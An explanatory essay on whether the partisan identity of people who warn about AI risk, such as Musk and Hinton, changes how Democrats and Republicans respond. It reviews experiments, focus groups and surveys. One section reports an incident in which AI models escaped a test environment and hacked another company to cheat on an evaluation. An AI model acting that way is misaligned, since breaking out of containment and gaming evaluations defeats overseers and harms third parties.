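# How the political identity of Elon Musk, Geoffrey Hinton and other AI risk warners affects Democrats and Republicans

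## How the identity of a speaker changes what partisans believe

Some of the best-known people who warn that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control or end humanity have visible political loyalties in the United States. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, spent heavily to elect Donald Trump in 2024. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has publicly known left-leaning views. Sam Altman heads OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Dario Amodei heads its rival Anthropic. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, hosts a populist podcast. Bernie Sanders is an independent senator from Vermont who sits with the Democrats. Leo XIV, the first pope born in the United States, leads a church with millions of members in both parties.

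A messenger effect is the difference in persuasion when the same message comes from one speaker rather than another, or from no named speaker. Suppose three newspapers print the sentence "advanced AI could lead to human extinction", and one attributes it to Musk, another to Hinton, and the third to nobody. There is a messenger effect if a Democrat finds the sentence less believable in the paper that quotes Musk, or a Republican in the one that quotes Hinton. Messenger effects are easy to confuse with favorability, which is the share of people with a good opinion of a person. The two are different because someone can admire Hinton but be unconcerned by the warning, or dislike Musk but agree with it.

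Few researchers have run this test with the names of real people who warn about AI risk, and the next section covers those who have. The experiments below concern welfare, immigration, trade, vaccines and other subjects, so applying their results to AI is an inference.

### Elite cues

An elite cue is a signal from a prominent person or group about what to think on an issue, which people use instead of studying the issue themselves. It is a party cue if its influence comes from the speaker's party. John Zaller's 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* gives the standard account of how such cues work.

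In Zaller's account, a person must first receive a message, which means encountering it and taking it in. People who follow politics closely receive far more messages than people who don't. The person then accepts or resists the message. People tend to resist messages that clash with their existing loyalties, but only if they notice the clash, and they often notice it from the speaker's identity. The messages they accept accumulate in memory as separate considerations, many of them contradictory. When a pollster calls, they answer from whatever considerations come to mind at that moment rather than from a stored opinion.

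The first two steps multiply:

P(change of mind) = P(receiving the message) × P(accepting it, once received)

The extinction warning can't change the minds of people who never hear it, while people who follow politics closely will also learn which side it came from. So the most attentive citizens adopt the consensus when leaders of both parties agree, and tend to be the most divided when leaders disagree. According to *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research*, when party leaders actively push different views on a scientific issue, college-educated Republicans and Democrats tend to differ more than their less educated counterparts, because they are better at recognizing cues and producing arguments to match. On this account, education doesn't protect people from the influence of party cues and may increase it.

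Zaller's model leaves open why people rely on cues. One possibility is that a cue carries information. A voter who shares Sanders's values but has read nothing about AI can reasonably guess that a position Sanders has studied would suit them too. The other possibility is that people adopt a position out of loyalty to their party, and would have adopted the opposite one just as readily. Both explanations predict movement toward an in-party speaker, one whom listeners identify with their own party, which is why the dispute has lasted so long. *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, by Guisinger and Saunders, reviews evidence on both sides from foreign policy. Adam Berinsky found that party cues changed support for a hypothetical military intervention in South Korea, while information about casualties had no statistically significant effect. But Michael Hiscox found that an endorsement from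 Nobel Prize-winning economists raised support for trade without mentioning a party.

### Experiments that kept the message and changed the speaker

The starkest evidence for loyalty comes from Cohen's 2003 paper *Party Over Policy*. Cohen gave 48 strongly liberal and 31 strongly conservative college students what looked like a newspaper report on a state welfare proposal. Some read about a plan more generous than any real program: almost $800 a month for a family with one child, full medical insurance, food stamps, and two years of college tuition. Others read about a plan harsher than any real one, with $250 a month and a lifetime limit of eighteen months. Cohen told half of the students that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans backed the plan, and the other half the reverse.

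On a scale from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favor), liberals averaged 5.46 when Democrats backed the plan and 3.15 when Republicans did. Conservatives averaged 5.49 when Republicans backed it and 2.69 when Democrats did. The plan's content had no detectable effect on which side liked it. When Cohen asked what had shaped their views, the students credited the plan's details and their own philosophy of government, and ranked the beliefs of "the typical Democrat or Republican" last.

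Cohen then added a condition with no party information, in which liberals preferred the generous plan to the harsh one, 4.75 to 3.31. When the plans had party labels, liberals preferred a harsh Democratic plan to a generous Republican one, 5.00 to 3.20, and those who said they knew a lot about welfare were no more resistant to the labels. Conservatives' preferences reversed in the same way. They reported reading the article just as closely as those who saw no labels, so they were not simply skipping the text.

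These samples were small and made up of students whom Cohen chose for their strong partisanship, and real parties are rarely so united. The reports also quoted politicians making their case, which mixes the messenger with the argument. Cohen addressed this with a follow-up that showed 29 liberals only the percentages, and support for the generous plan still fell from 5.20 to 4.07 when Democrats opposed it. Cohen expected strong effects only where an issue's merits are ambiguous and the party seems relevant to it. The merits of extinction warnings are surely ambiguous to most people, but it is less clear whether a party seems relevant to them.

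The welfare experiments used whole parties as the cue, while Stephen Nicholson used named politicians. *Polarizing cues* (2014), his summary for the *American Journal of Political Science* of work he published there in 2012, describes how he asked people about immigration reform and housing foreclosures during the 2008 presidential campaign. A control group saw only the policy. Other groups also learned that Barack Obama supported it or that John McCain did (the two candidates took the same position). Neither man's endorsement raised support among his own party's voters, but each pushed the other party's voters away from the policy. Moving away from a position because a disliked speaker holds it is called backlash. Nicholson also tested party labels and concluded that politicians repel the other side's voters more than parties do.

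If this result carried over to AI, attaching Musk's name to a warning would reduce support among Democrats without raising it among Republicans. But the people in this test saw little more than a short policy description and a name, while a warning usually comes with some sort of argument.

*Is it the Message or the Messenger?* (Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst, 2023) varied the speaker while keeping the argument the same. In the weeks around the 2020 election, the researchers played excerpts of real speeches on immigration to 13,099 Republicans and Democrats. Each excerpt had two recordings, one in the voice of the president who gave the speech (Obama or Trump) and one by a voice actor who did not name him. Each president had said both welcoming and restrictive things about immigrants in a single speech, so the researchers could take one excerpt of each kind from each speech. A control group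 heard nothing. Afterwards everyone answered 16 questions, and the researchers averaged the answers into an index of immigration views.

Comparing the control group with the actor's listeners shows the effect of the words alone, and comparing the actor's listeners with the president's shows the added effect of the speaker. The words alone shifted views in seven of eight comparisons, by roughly 3 to 5%, even though the excerpts contained rhetoric and little evidence. The speaker made a difference in only two of the eight. Trump's welcoming speech lowered Republicans' anti-immigrant score by 2.7% when the actor read it, and by a further 4.1% when Trump delivered it. Obama's speech on enforcement lowered Democrats' pro-immigrant score by 4.2% when the actor read it, and by a further 3.4% when Obama delivered it. In both cases, the president was telling his own side something it did not expect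 to hear from him.

A speaker whom listeners identify with the opposing party made no significant difference in either direction. Republicans who heard Obama's welcoming speech still moved toward it, which is evidence against treating Nicholson's backlash as a general law. The most likely explanation for the difference is that listeners given only a name react to the name, while several paragraphs of speech give them something else to react to. The design may also understate the messenger's role, since listeners knew that the actor was reading a president's words, and in one group more than half guessed which president.

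Afrouzi and colleagues put the pattern into a formula. A speaker s adds persuasive force to a message m in favor of a claim ω when this product is above zero:

(1 − P(s | m)) × (P(ω | s, m) − P(ω | not s, m))

The left-hand factor is surprise, which is large when a listener who heard only the words would not have guessed the speaker. The right-hand factor is relative reliability, or how much more likely the claim seems when it comes from this speaker rather than someone else. Because the two factors are multiplied, a trusted leader who says the expected thing adds nothing, and neither does a surprising speaker whom the audience considers no more reliable than anyone else. The reliability factor can be negative, so the formula allows for backlash, although the experiment did not find it.

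### Arguments that survive a party leader's disagreement

A much larger experiment gives reason to doubt that people normally let their party's position override everything else, as Cohen's students seemed to do. For *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging* (2023), Tappin, Berinsky and Rand surveyed more than 5,000 people who had voted for Trump or Joe Biden in 2020, on 24 policy issues. Before giving an opinion, each respondent saw their own party leader's position, a message arguing against that position, both, or neither.

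*Research finds Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023), a summary from MIT, gives the example of waterboarding, which Trump had said works. Some Trump voters read a paragraph, based on a 2014 Senate report, about how rarely such techniques had produced reliable intelligence. Their views moved toward the paragraph's conclusion, and moved about as far when they had just read that Trump disagreed.

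Tappin and colleagues found that the leader's position still often shifted opinion more than the message did, but they did not find that either interfered with the other. People seemed to add the cue and the argument together as separate pieces of information, as the informational account of cues predicts and the loyalty account does not. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reran the analysis and found that the results held up. However, the experiment presented leaders' positions without the justifications and talking points that partisan media normally add. Bannon's listeners, for example, do not hear his view of AI as one neutral line. The experiment also tested arguments that opposed the position of the participant's own leader, so it does not show how people treat an argument made by a politician they dislike.

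More recently, Tappin and McKay found in two large experiments that information about a policy weakened the party cue. Encouraging people to think harder about politics did not, on its own, measurably reduce the party's influence (NOMIS Foundation, *Policy over party*, 2026). This is slightly at odds with the earlier result, because if the effects of cues and arguments simply add together, extra information shouldn't weaken the cue. Perhaps a description of a policy tells people what they would otherwise have inferred from the cue, while an argument about a policy they already understand only gives them another reason to support or oppose it. If so, the speaker's politics should matter most for a one-line extinction warning and less for an explanation of how an AI system could slip out of human control.

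### Why the issue matters as much as the speaker

Comparing the issues resolves some of the conflict between these experiments. Guisinger and Saunders ran nine experiments in a single 2012 survey of about 2,000 people. On each issue, they gave everyone the same background, then gave some respondents an expert view attributed to unnamed experts, Democratic experts or Republican experts.

Democratic and Republican voters did not differ much on Chinese currency manipulation, and the experts' party made little difference to how persuasive they were. Among Republicans who heard no expert view, 68% favored retaliating with tariffs, which the experts opposed. That share fell by 21 points when the view came from unnamed experts, by 24 when it came from Democratic experts, and by 25 when it came from Republican ones. Cap and trade, a scheme to limit greenhouse gases, already divided the parties, with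 roughly 60% of Democrats and under 20% of Republicans in favor. Unnamed experts changed almost nobody's mind about it. Attributing the same view to Republican economists raised support among Republicans by 11 points and lowered it among Democrats by 11.

How much a speaker's party matters depends on how far Democrats and Republicans already disagree about AI risk. While their views are broadly similar, a warning should persuade both parties reasonably well, whether it comes from a Democrat, a Republican or a scientist aligned with neither. If the partisan gap (the difference between Democrats and Republicans on the same survey question, in percentage points) becomes wide, people will be persuaded only by speakers from their own party, and warnings from the other party may backfire, as happened with climate change. Guisinger and Saunders point out that prominent people who raise an issue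 also make it more visible, which can itself polarize the public and leave them unable to persuade half their audience.

Research on COVID-19 vaccination shows how endorsements affect people on a technical subject that is already political. *Endorsements vs. information* reports that partisan endorsers often lowered people's intentions to get vaccinated and that Trump's endorsement polarized them, while expert guidance and nonpartisan information often helped and rarely divided people. But Afrouzi and colleagues cite work by Bradley Larsen and co-authors in which a video of Trump encouraging vaccination on Fox News raised vaccination rates. The findings are compatible if the video mostly reached people who trusted Trump, which seems plausible, but they are a reason not to call any speaker simply good or bad for a cause.

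Solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, is perhaps the closest comparison to AI risk in this literature because it is also an unfamiliar technology. In the experiment reported in *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions*, Republicans rated their trust in a messenger at 4.07 out of 10 when the messenger shared their party and 3.04 when the messenger belonged to the other party. Democrats gave ratings of 5.77 and 4.51. Support for the technology rose much less, from 3.48 to 3.85 among Republicans and from 5.54 to 5.95 among Democrats. Shared party therefore affected trust in the messenger about three times as much as it affected support for the technology. This suggests that polls showing a warner is popular with one party and loathed by the other probably exaggerate how much the warner changes what people believe.

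### Credibility and speaking against interest

Psychologists usually divide a speaker's credibility into expertise, which is whether the speaker is in a position to know the truth, and trustworthiness, which is whether the speaker will tell it. Party affiliation mainly affects judgments of trustworthiness. A Republican can accept that Hinton understands neural networks better than almost anyone and still suspect that his warning is biased by a preference for regulation. Similarly, a Democrat can recognize Musk's experience building AI companies but trust his warning less because of his politics.

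Speakers can avoid that discount by arguing against their own interest. If a statement appears to hurt the speaker or the speaker's side, listeners cannot dismiss it as self-serving. Cohen found something similar in the welfare experiment, though he had not predicted it. Students on both sides rated the generous plan higher than the harsh one when Republicans sponsored the plans (4.94 to 3.70), and leaned toward the harsh one when Democrats did (4.59 to 3.88, just short of statistical significance). A party was more persuasive when it backed a plan people did not expect it to support. Cohen offered three possible reasons: people trust speakers who argue against their own presumed biases, people like moderates, and people pay closer attention to a surprise.

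Trump's welcoming speech on immigration was out of character for everyone who heard it, but hearing it in his own voice made a difference only to Republicans. This suggests that speaking against interest helps with an audience that already has some trust in the speaker, but doesn't create trust where there is none. Cohen's students, by contrast, responded to the surprise whichever party it came from. The later immigration experiment probably deserves more weight because it is far larger and used real speeches, though it tested only two men on one issue.

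It is also unclear which warnings about AI go against the speaker's interest. Hinton's seem to, because they reflect badly on the work that made him famous. When the head of an AI company says that the technology could kill everyone, one listener hears an admission that is bad for business, while another hears an advertisement for the product's power or a bid for rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. By the logic of the formula above, a warning also has little surprise left once a speaker has repeated it for ten years, however much it once seemed to go against their interest.

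### A worked example, and the effect of name recognition

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an extinction warning with no name attached raises belief in the risk by 5 points among both Democrats and Republicans. An in-party speaker adds 2 points to that effect and an out-party speaker subtracts 6, so the backlash is larger than the attraction, as in Nicholson's result. If a well-known Republican gives the warning, belief rises by 5 + 2 = 7 points among Republicans and changes by 5 − 6 = −1 point among Democrats, who end up believing in the risk slightly less than if nobody had warned them. If a well-known Democrat gives it, belief rises by 7 points among Democrats and falls by 1 point among Republicans.

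Name recognition, the share of people who know who a speaker is, limits how many can react to the speaker's politics. If only 30% of each party recognize this Republican, the other 70% respond to the message alone and move 5 points. The average shift is then 5 + 0.3 × 2 = 5.6 points among Republicans and 5 − 0.3 × 6 = 3.2 points among Democrats.

| Who gives the warning (invented numbers) | Republicans | Democrats | Partisan gap this opens |
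|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody named | +5 | +5 | 0 |
| A Republican whom everyone recognizes | +7 | −1 | 8 |
| A Republican whom 30% recognize | +5.6 | +3.2 | 2.4 |

With these figures, recognition would have to exceed five in six (about 83%) before the warning did net harm among Democrats. This calculation assumes that the effects of the message and the messenger add together. Tappin and colleagues found support for that assumption with in-party leaders, but none of the experiments above established it for backlash.

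The messenger effect depends on people knowing the speaker's politics, not just the name. Many people may know Hinton as a famous AI scientist but have no idea how he votes, so to them he is an expert with no party. In most of these experiments, nearly all participants know the speaker's politics, because the message either carries a party label or is attributed to a president everybody knows. The results will therefore overstate the effect for a speaker whose politics most Americans don't know, at least until a headline mentions them.

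Fame also helps a warning reach more people, which is the first step in Zaller's model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an unattributed warning reaches 10% of the public and the famous Republican's reaches 60%. Averaged over everyone in each party, including those who never heard it, the unattributed warning raises belief by half a point. The famous Republican's warning raises it by 4.2 points among Republicans and lowers it by 0.6 among Democrats. If the parties are of equal size, the average gain is 1.8 points, more than three times the unattributed warning's effect, but all of the new believers are Republicans.

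## Tests that named the people warning about AI

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) comes closest to testing these speakers directly. Engagious, a message-testing firm, held two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, on July 28 and 29 and on August 13 and 20, 2026. It wanted a script about AI risk that would work on all four groups.

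In a dial test, people listen to a script and turn a dial up when they like or believe what they are hearing and down when they don't. Software plots the average reading over the course of the script, so researchers can see at which sentences it fell. A moderator then asks participants why they reacted as they did. The method is good at finding weak passages but less good at explaining why they are weak, because everyone in a round hears the same script.

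In both rounds, the script started with problems people already worry about, such as jobs and harm to children, then moved to catastrophic risks and ended with proposals for regulation. In Round 1, the argument for taking these risks seriously was that Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned about them and were running the companies that make the technology. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

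For Round 2, Engagious replaced the three names with a plain account of a recent event. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its AI models had escaped a controlled test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The models did this to cheat on the evaluation they were taking, as Kahn and Forlini reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (2026).

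Engagious reports that the change had "a sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Future risks that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible. The firm concluded that the new script worked with men and women of both ideologies.

The script named Musk, Altman and Amodei together, so the result cannot be attributed to any one of them. If only party cues mattered, Musk's name should have helped with conservatives and hurt with liberals, but the opposite happened. Perhaps the other two names outweighed his. Perhaps conservatives thought of all three as rich technology executives, as the script introduced them, and did not think of Musk as a Republican. Or they may have found the risks far-fetched, whoever was warning them. There was no version that named nobody, so there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

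The comparison between rounds doesn't isolate the effect of the names either, because Engagious removed them at the same time as it added the incident. It also replaced a poorly received claim that AI is making people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanizing. In the new script, Engagious acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which may be why participants started bringing up *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*. The second script might have done just as well with the three names left in.

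Round 2 still had a messenger in a sense, because the story came from OpenAI. Altman himself called it "a significant security incident", according to Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. A company speaks against its own interest more plainly when it admits that its product broke into another firm's systems than when its chief executive predicts a future disaster. If participants realized that OpenAI had admitted the incident, part of the improvement could still be a messenger effect.

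Engagious's summary omits the number of participants, the sponsor and the dial scores, so "fairly convincing" and "sizable" are the firm's judgments, and readers can't calculate a margin of error for them. The firm also sorted people by ideology, which overlaps with party but isn't the same. Focus groups like these can at most suggest what a proper experiment should test.

Participants in Round 1 supported six specific regulations, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives who dismissed the warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei still wanted such measures, though they were warier of "more regulation" as a general idea.

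### Early studies of articles and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organization that tries to raise public awareness of extinction risks, ran two earlier studies that named people warning about AI, one in December 2022 and one in April 2023. They are now mainly of historical interest because ChatGPT had only just come out when the first one began, and Musk had not yet endorsed Trump.

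Alexia Georgiadis ran the first study, which Otto summarized in *Paper Summary* (2023). Georgiadis recruited American and Dutch adults through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research, and surveyed ten groups of 50. Each group saw one item. One group watched a video of Musk warning about AI, and another watched a video of the YouTuber PewDiePie doing the same. A CNN segment and a CNBC article featured the fears of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had died in 2018. The other six items were newspaper and magazine articles, three of them in Dutch.

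Before and after seeing the item, participants listed the events they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next century and estimated the probability that AI would cause it. Georgiadis counted someone's awareness as raised if AI moved up their list or appeared on it for the first time. By that measure, each item raised awareness in 26% to 64% of the people who saw it, with an average of 40%. The average probability estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

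The CNN segment about Hawking was one of the strongest items. In the discussion under Otto's summary, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller suggested that this was because people saw Hawking as a genius and not as a polarizing figure, unlike Musk or PewDiePie. If so, that would be evidence that a scientist with no visible party persuades better than a celebrity with enemies. But Jakub Kraus replied that the CNBC article was mostly about Hawking too, and its effects were unremarkable. Both items also mention Musk, and most of the CNN segment is an interview with James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker whom Kraus thought an excellent speaker. Hawking's reputation therefore probably explains little of the segment's success.

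In the second study, the Observatory split 350 Americans into seven groups of 50 and showed each group a different item. It asked the same questions as before and also had people rate their concern from 0 to 10.

| Item (April 2023) | Awareness raised | Rise in estimated probability of extinction | Rise in concern (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, on how to stop AI going rogue | 52% | about 8 points | 1.5 |
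| CNN, interview with computer scientist Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC, interview with Gary Marcus of New York University | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| Time, article by Eliezer Yudkowsky calling for a shutdown | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| Time, article by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | between 30% and 48% | about 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News article on a warning from Hinton | about 30% | about 4 points | 0.9 |
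| Fox News video of a White House response | about 30% | about 8 points | 0.7 |

The Observatory's explanation is that people are more persuaded by outlets they trust. For The Economist, CNBC, CNN and Time, over 80% of participants who saw an item from the outlet had some trust in it, compared with 55% and 62% for the two Fox News items. The Observatory also suggested that well-known people and professors might have helped the more successful items. But the Fox News article carried a warning from Hinton, one of the field's most eminent professors, and came last or close to last on every measure, which is hard to reconcile with that second idea.

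The Fox News results are weaker evidence than they appear. The video showed the White House responding to other people's concerns, so it was hardly a warning, yet it raised the estimated probability of extinction about as much as The Economist did. The groups were so small that the 18-point gap in awareness between either Fox item and the CNN interview has a margin of error of about 19 points, so it could be due to chance. The gap between the two Fox items combined and the top four items is 19 points, with a margin of about 11. That gap is probably not due to chance alone, although picking the top four after seeing the results exaggerates it. The cause could be the outlet, the content or the length, since longer items tended to do better.

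Neither study had a control group. Someone who watches a video about AI killing everyone and then answers the same question about human extinction again can easily guess what the researchers hope to find. Some of the measured increase must come from that. This effect should inflate the results for all the items to some degree, so it weakens comparisons between items less than it weakens the claim that any of them worked. The awareness measure also counted only increases, so it could not detect backlash. A speaker who repelled as many people as he attracted would still have appeared to raise awareness.

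The sample is a more serious problem for the question of party. Peter Wildeford pointed out in the same discussion that people on Prolific are well educated and liberal, and that 74% of them had voted for Biden over Trump. Such people unsurprisingly trust Fox News less than CNN. A Republican sample might have reversed the ranking. The Observatory said the Fox items may have strongly influenced the people who did trust the channel, but it did not break the results down by party.

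The Observatory still opens its surveys by asking Americans about the most likely causes of extinction. The share who mention AI without prompting rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The surveys are rough, with about 300 people in the latest, and the Observatory puts little weight on the 34% by itself, but the upward trend is clear enough. Most people who watched a video of Musk in 2022 did not already have AI in mind as an extinction risk. Many viewers today do, and they may have opinions about the people they heard it from.

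### Experiments that changed the source

Better experiments on AI messages vary the type of source but leave out names and parties. The largest, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta's *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025), randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to five groups. Two groups read that AI could sharply reduce the energy use of buildings, and two read that AI's own electricity demand could rival that of whole countries. Within each pair, one text cited a scientific source and the other cited a news article. The fifth group read nothing.

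Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The group that had read nothing averaged 8.5. The positive text raised this by 20.4 points when it came from scientists and by 20.7 when it came from the news, while the negative text lowered it by 28.4 and 30.4. Switching from the negative to the positive text moved the average rating by about 50 points, while switching the source moved it by two at most. The source significantly affected only one of more than a dozen outcomes, which is roughly as many as chance would produce. That outcome was how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge.

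Who warns about AI may still matter, because this experiment didn't name the scientists and few people have strong feelings about an unnamed scientist. The two versions of each text differed by only a few words, such as "a recent scientific study" in place of "a recent news article", and the news articles were also reporting scientists' work. The experiment does suggest that the label "scientist" adds little by itself to a message that contains specific figures, so Hinton's profession may make his warnings less persuasive than people assume. It was also too small to rule out modest effects. Brodeur and colleagues planned for at least 394 people per group, enough to detect a difference of about 10 percentage points on a question that splits people evenly, but not a difference of 4 points.

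In *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, Mitts and Raviv (2024) examined how elites influence public opinion about AI and whether the subject is becoming politicized. In a representative US survey, they randomized the content and source of messages about AI and measured support for regulation. The abstract describes the design but not the results. The messages were about racial bias, job automation and the social effects of language models, so even if the source had a large effect, the study would not show whether the same is true for warnings about extinction.

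*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports an experiment by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative-leaning research group. The researchers showed almost 6,200 Americans real statements about AI by well-known people, with the names removed, and did extra interviews in five Republican-leaning states and Michigan. Sixty percent agreed with a statement by Pope Leo XIV that builders of AI should cultivate moral discernment, and 44% with one by the Republican senator Josh Hawley that AI works against ordinary workers. Fewer agreed with statements in favor of AI: 38% with Altman's that AI-driven scientific progress would bring enormous gains, and 32% with the investor Marc Andreessen's that developing AI is a moral obligation.

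These figures show how popular the words are when respondents aren't told who said them. The survey had no second group that saw the same words with the names attached, so it can't measure a messenger effect. None of the quotations was a warning of extinction, either.

Toscano and Stone did randomize party in another part of the survey. They asked people whether a position on AI would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate in their district, and randomly varied the position and the candidate's party. Trump voters and Harris voters both favored candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. But answers about voting reflect party loyalty as well as the appeal of a policy, since a Trump voter can fully agree with a Democratic candidate and still not vote for them.

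*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes an experiment from an Oxford master's dissertation with 1,200 American participants. Fear and the credibility of the message were the main factors in raising people's perception of AI risk. Conveying that regulation could work seemed to matter even more for winning support for regulation. A speaker's party could plausibly affect credibility, so the experiment gives a reason to expect that speakers matter at least somewhat. But a message can also be credible because of its content, as the account of the Hugging Face incident was.

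### Whom people say they trust

*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette's survey for the Future of Life Institute, asked 2,000 American adults whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI. AI researchers at universities came first, and international bodies, AI researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists also did well.

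One in five respondents trusted nobody on AI safety. The share was 29% among conservatives and 31% among Republican women. These figures fit the conservative focus groups' reaction to Musk, Altman and Amodei, but the fit is only suggestive because most conservatives did name someone they trusted. If many conservatives trust nobody on AI safety, replacing one famous warner with another may not achieve much with them, but an event they can judge for themselves might.

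Thirty percent of the people who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact trusted nobody, so they evidently did not need a trusted messenger to become worried. Distrust may even be part of the reason they worry, if they think everyone involved with AI, including the people warning about it, is acting out of self-interest. People who scored lowest on a quiz about what AI can do trusted company executives and engineers as much as university and nonprofit researchers, so Altman and Amodei may be most credible with the people who know least about AI.

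Answers to questions about trust are a poor guide to persuasion. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, attributing a claim to scientists gave it almost no advantage, although stated trust would predict some. The solar geoengineering study likewise found a much larger effect on trust than on support. Trust questions are also about categories of people, and real warners belong to several. Hinton has been a university researcher and a Google employee, and people who follow his politics regard him as left-wing. A Republican who says they trust "AI researchers at universities" may therefore not trust Hinton.

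### The missing experiment

The right experiment would randomly assign people to groups that read the same warning about AI. One group would see it without a name, and each of the others would see it with the name of a different speaker, such as Musk, Hinton, Altman or Amodei. Everyone would then answer the same question about the risk, and the researchers would report the results for Republicans and Democrats separately. Adding a group that reads nothing about AI would show whether naming an out-party speaker only weakens the warning or causes backlash, leaving people less worried than if they had never read it.

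A suitable text is hard to find because researchers should not attribute statements to real people who did not make them. Hinton, Altman and Amodei all signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023, so researchers could truthfully attribute that sentence to any of them. Musk did not sign it, so including him would require a paraphrase that is true of all four, such as "has warned that AI could end humanity".

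A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026) found that 84.2% of Republicans and 85.2% of Democrats see AI as at least somewhat risky for society. Because the parties start only one point apart, any gap that opened up in an experiment using this question would be easy to see. But about 85% of people already say yes, which leaves little room for a warning to raise the number. Asking about extinction or loss of control would leave more room, although *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that extinction was the least motivating of six themes in messages that named no speaker.

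The main obstacle is size. Suppose the researchers want to detect a 4-point difference between the parties in how they respond to a name. The quantity to estimate is

(Republicans with the name − Republicans without it) − (Democrats with the name − Democrats without it)

where each term is the percentage who consider the risk serious. It would be simpler to compare Republicans and Democrats who saw the name, but that comparison would include any disagreement the parties already had. Subtracting the no-name groups removes it, at the price of more random error, since the estimate now depends on four percentages, each with its own error.

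By the usual standards, an experiment should have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of finding one that isn't there. This means that the effect has to be 2.8 times its standard error. For a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, which is the worst case, the number needed in each of the four groups is

n = 2.8² × 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.04² = 4,900

That comes to 19,600 people for one speaker. Each additional speaker requires only 9,800 more, because all the speakers can be compared with the same no-name group.

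| Difference to detect between the parties | People per party in each version | Total, one speaker | Total, four speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 4,900 | 19,600 | 49,000 |
| 4 points, with each person's opinion also measured beforehand | 2,500 | 10,000 | 25,000 |
| 10 points | 784 | 3,136 | 7,840 |

The second row assumes a correlation of 0.7 between people's answers before and after reading, which lets the researchers remove about half of the random variation. The Observatory's studies asked before-and-after questions but had no control group, so they couldn't use the answers this way. Two of its groups of 50 would have had to differ by about 28 points for researchers to detect the difference reliably, even before splitting them by party.

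All of this is feasible. The immigration experiment with Obama's and Trump's speeches had 13,099 participants. Brodeur and colleagues paid 75 cents a person, and at that rate, paying 25,000 people would cost about $19,000 before the platform's fees. The real cost would be higher because half of the participants should be Republicans, and Prolific has few.

The calculation depends on how many participants know the speaker's politics. If only 30% do, a 4-point difference overall requires a difference of about 13 points among them. A null result for Hinton could therefore mean that his politics don't matter or that few people know them. To tell which, the researchers would have to ask people which party they associate with each speaker, preferably in a separate survey some weeks earlier. Asking just before the warning would draw attention to the speaker's politics, and the warning could affect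 answers given afterwards.

The same design could also settle what Engagious left open. Half of the participants in each group, chosen at random, would read a short account of the Hugging Face incident along with the warning. This requires no extra participants, because data from everyone can be used to estimate both the effect of the name and the effect of the incident. But it would take four times as many participants to measure, with the same precision, whether reading about the incident reduces the effect of the name.

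## Elon Musk, before and after his move into Republican politics

Nobody has run that experiment, but Musk's career comes close to a natural one. He has warned about AI in much the same terms since 2014, while going from a businessman with no firm party to one of the Republican Party's biggest donors. If a speaker's party matters as much as the theory of elite cues implies, Democrats should have become less receptive to his warning and Republicans more so.

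### Twelve years of warnings and a change of party

In October 2014, Musk said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, and compared building it to summoning a demon. At the National Governors Association meeting in July 2017, he called it a fundamental risk to civilization and urged governors of both parties to regulate it before a disaster happened. In March 2023, he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In August 2024, he said California should probably pass SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it.

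Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said on the talk show *The View* on September 9, 2026 that Musk had put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%, according to TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026). Musk had also said, in an earlier conversation on Cruz's podcast, that it might happen within 5 to 10 years. He had already given the 10 to 20% range publicly in March 2024, when he said he probably agreed with Hinton's estimate. A researcher could therefore truthfully attribute the same estimate to a Trump supporter and to a left-leaning scientist.

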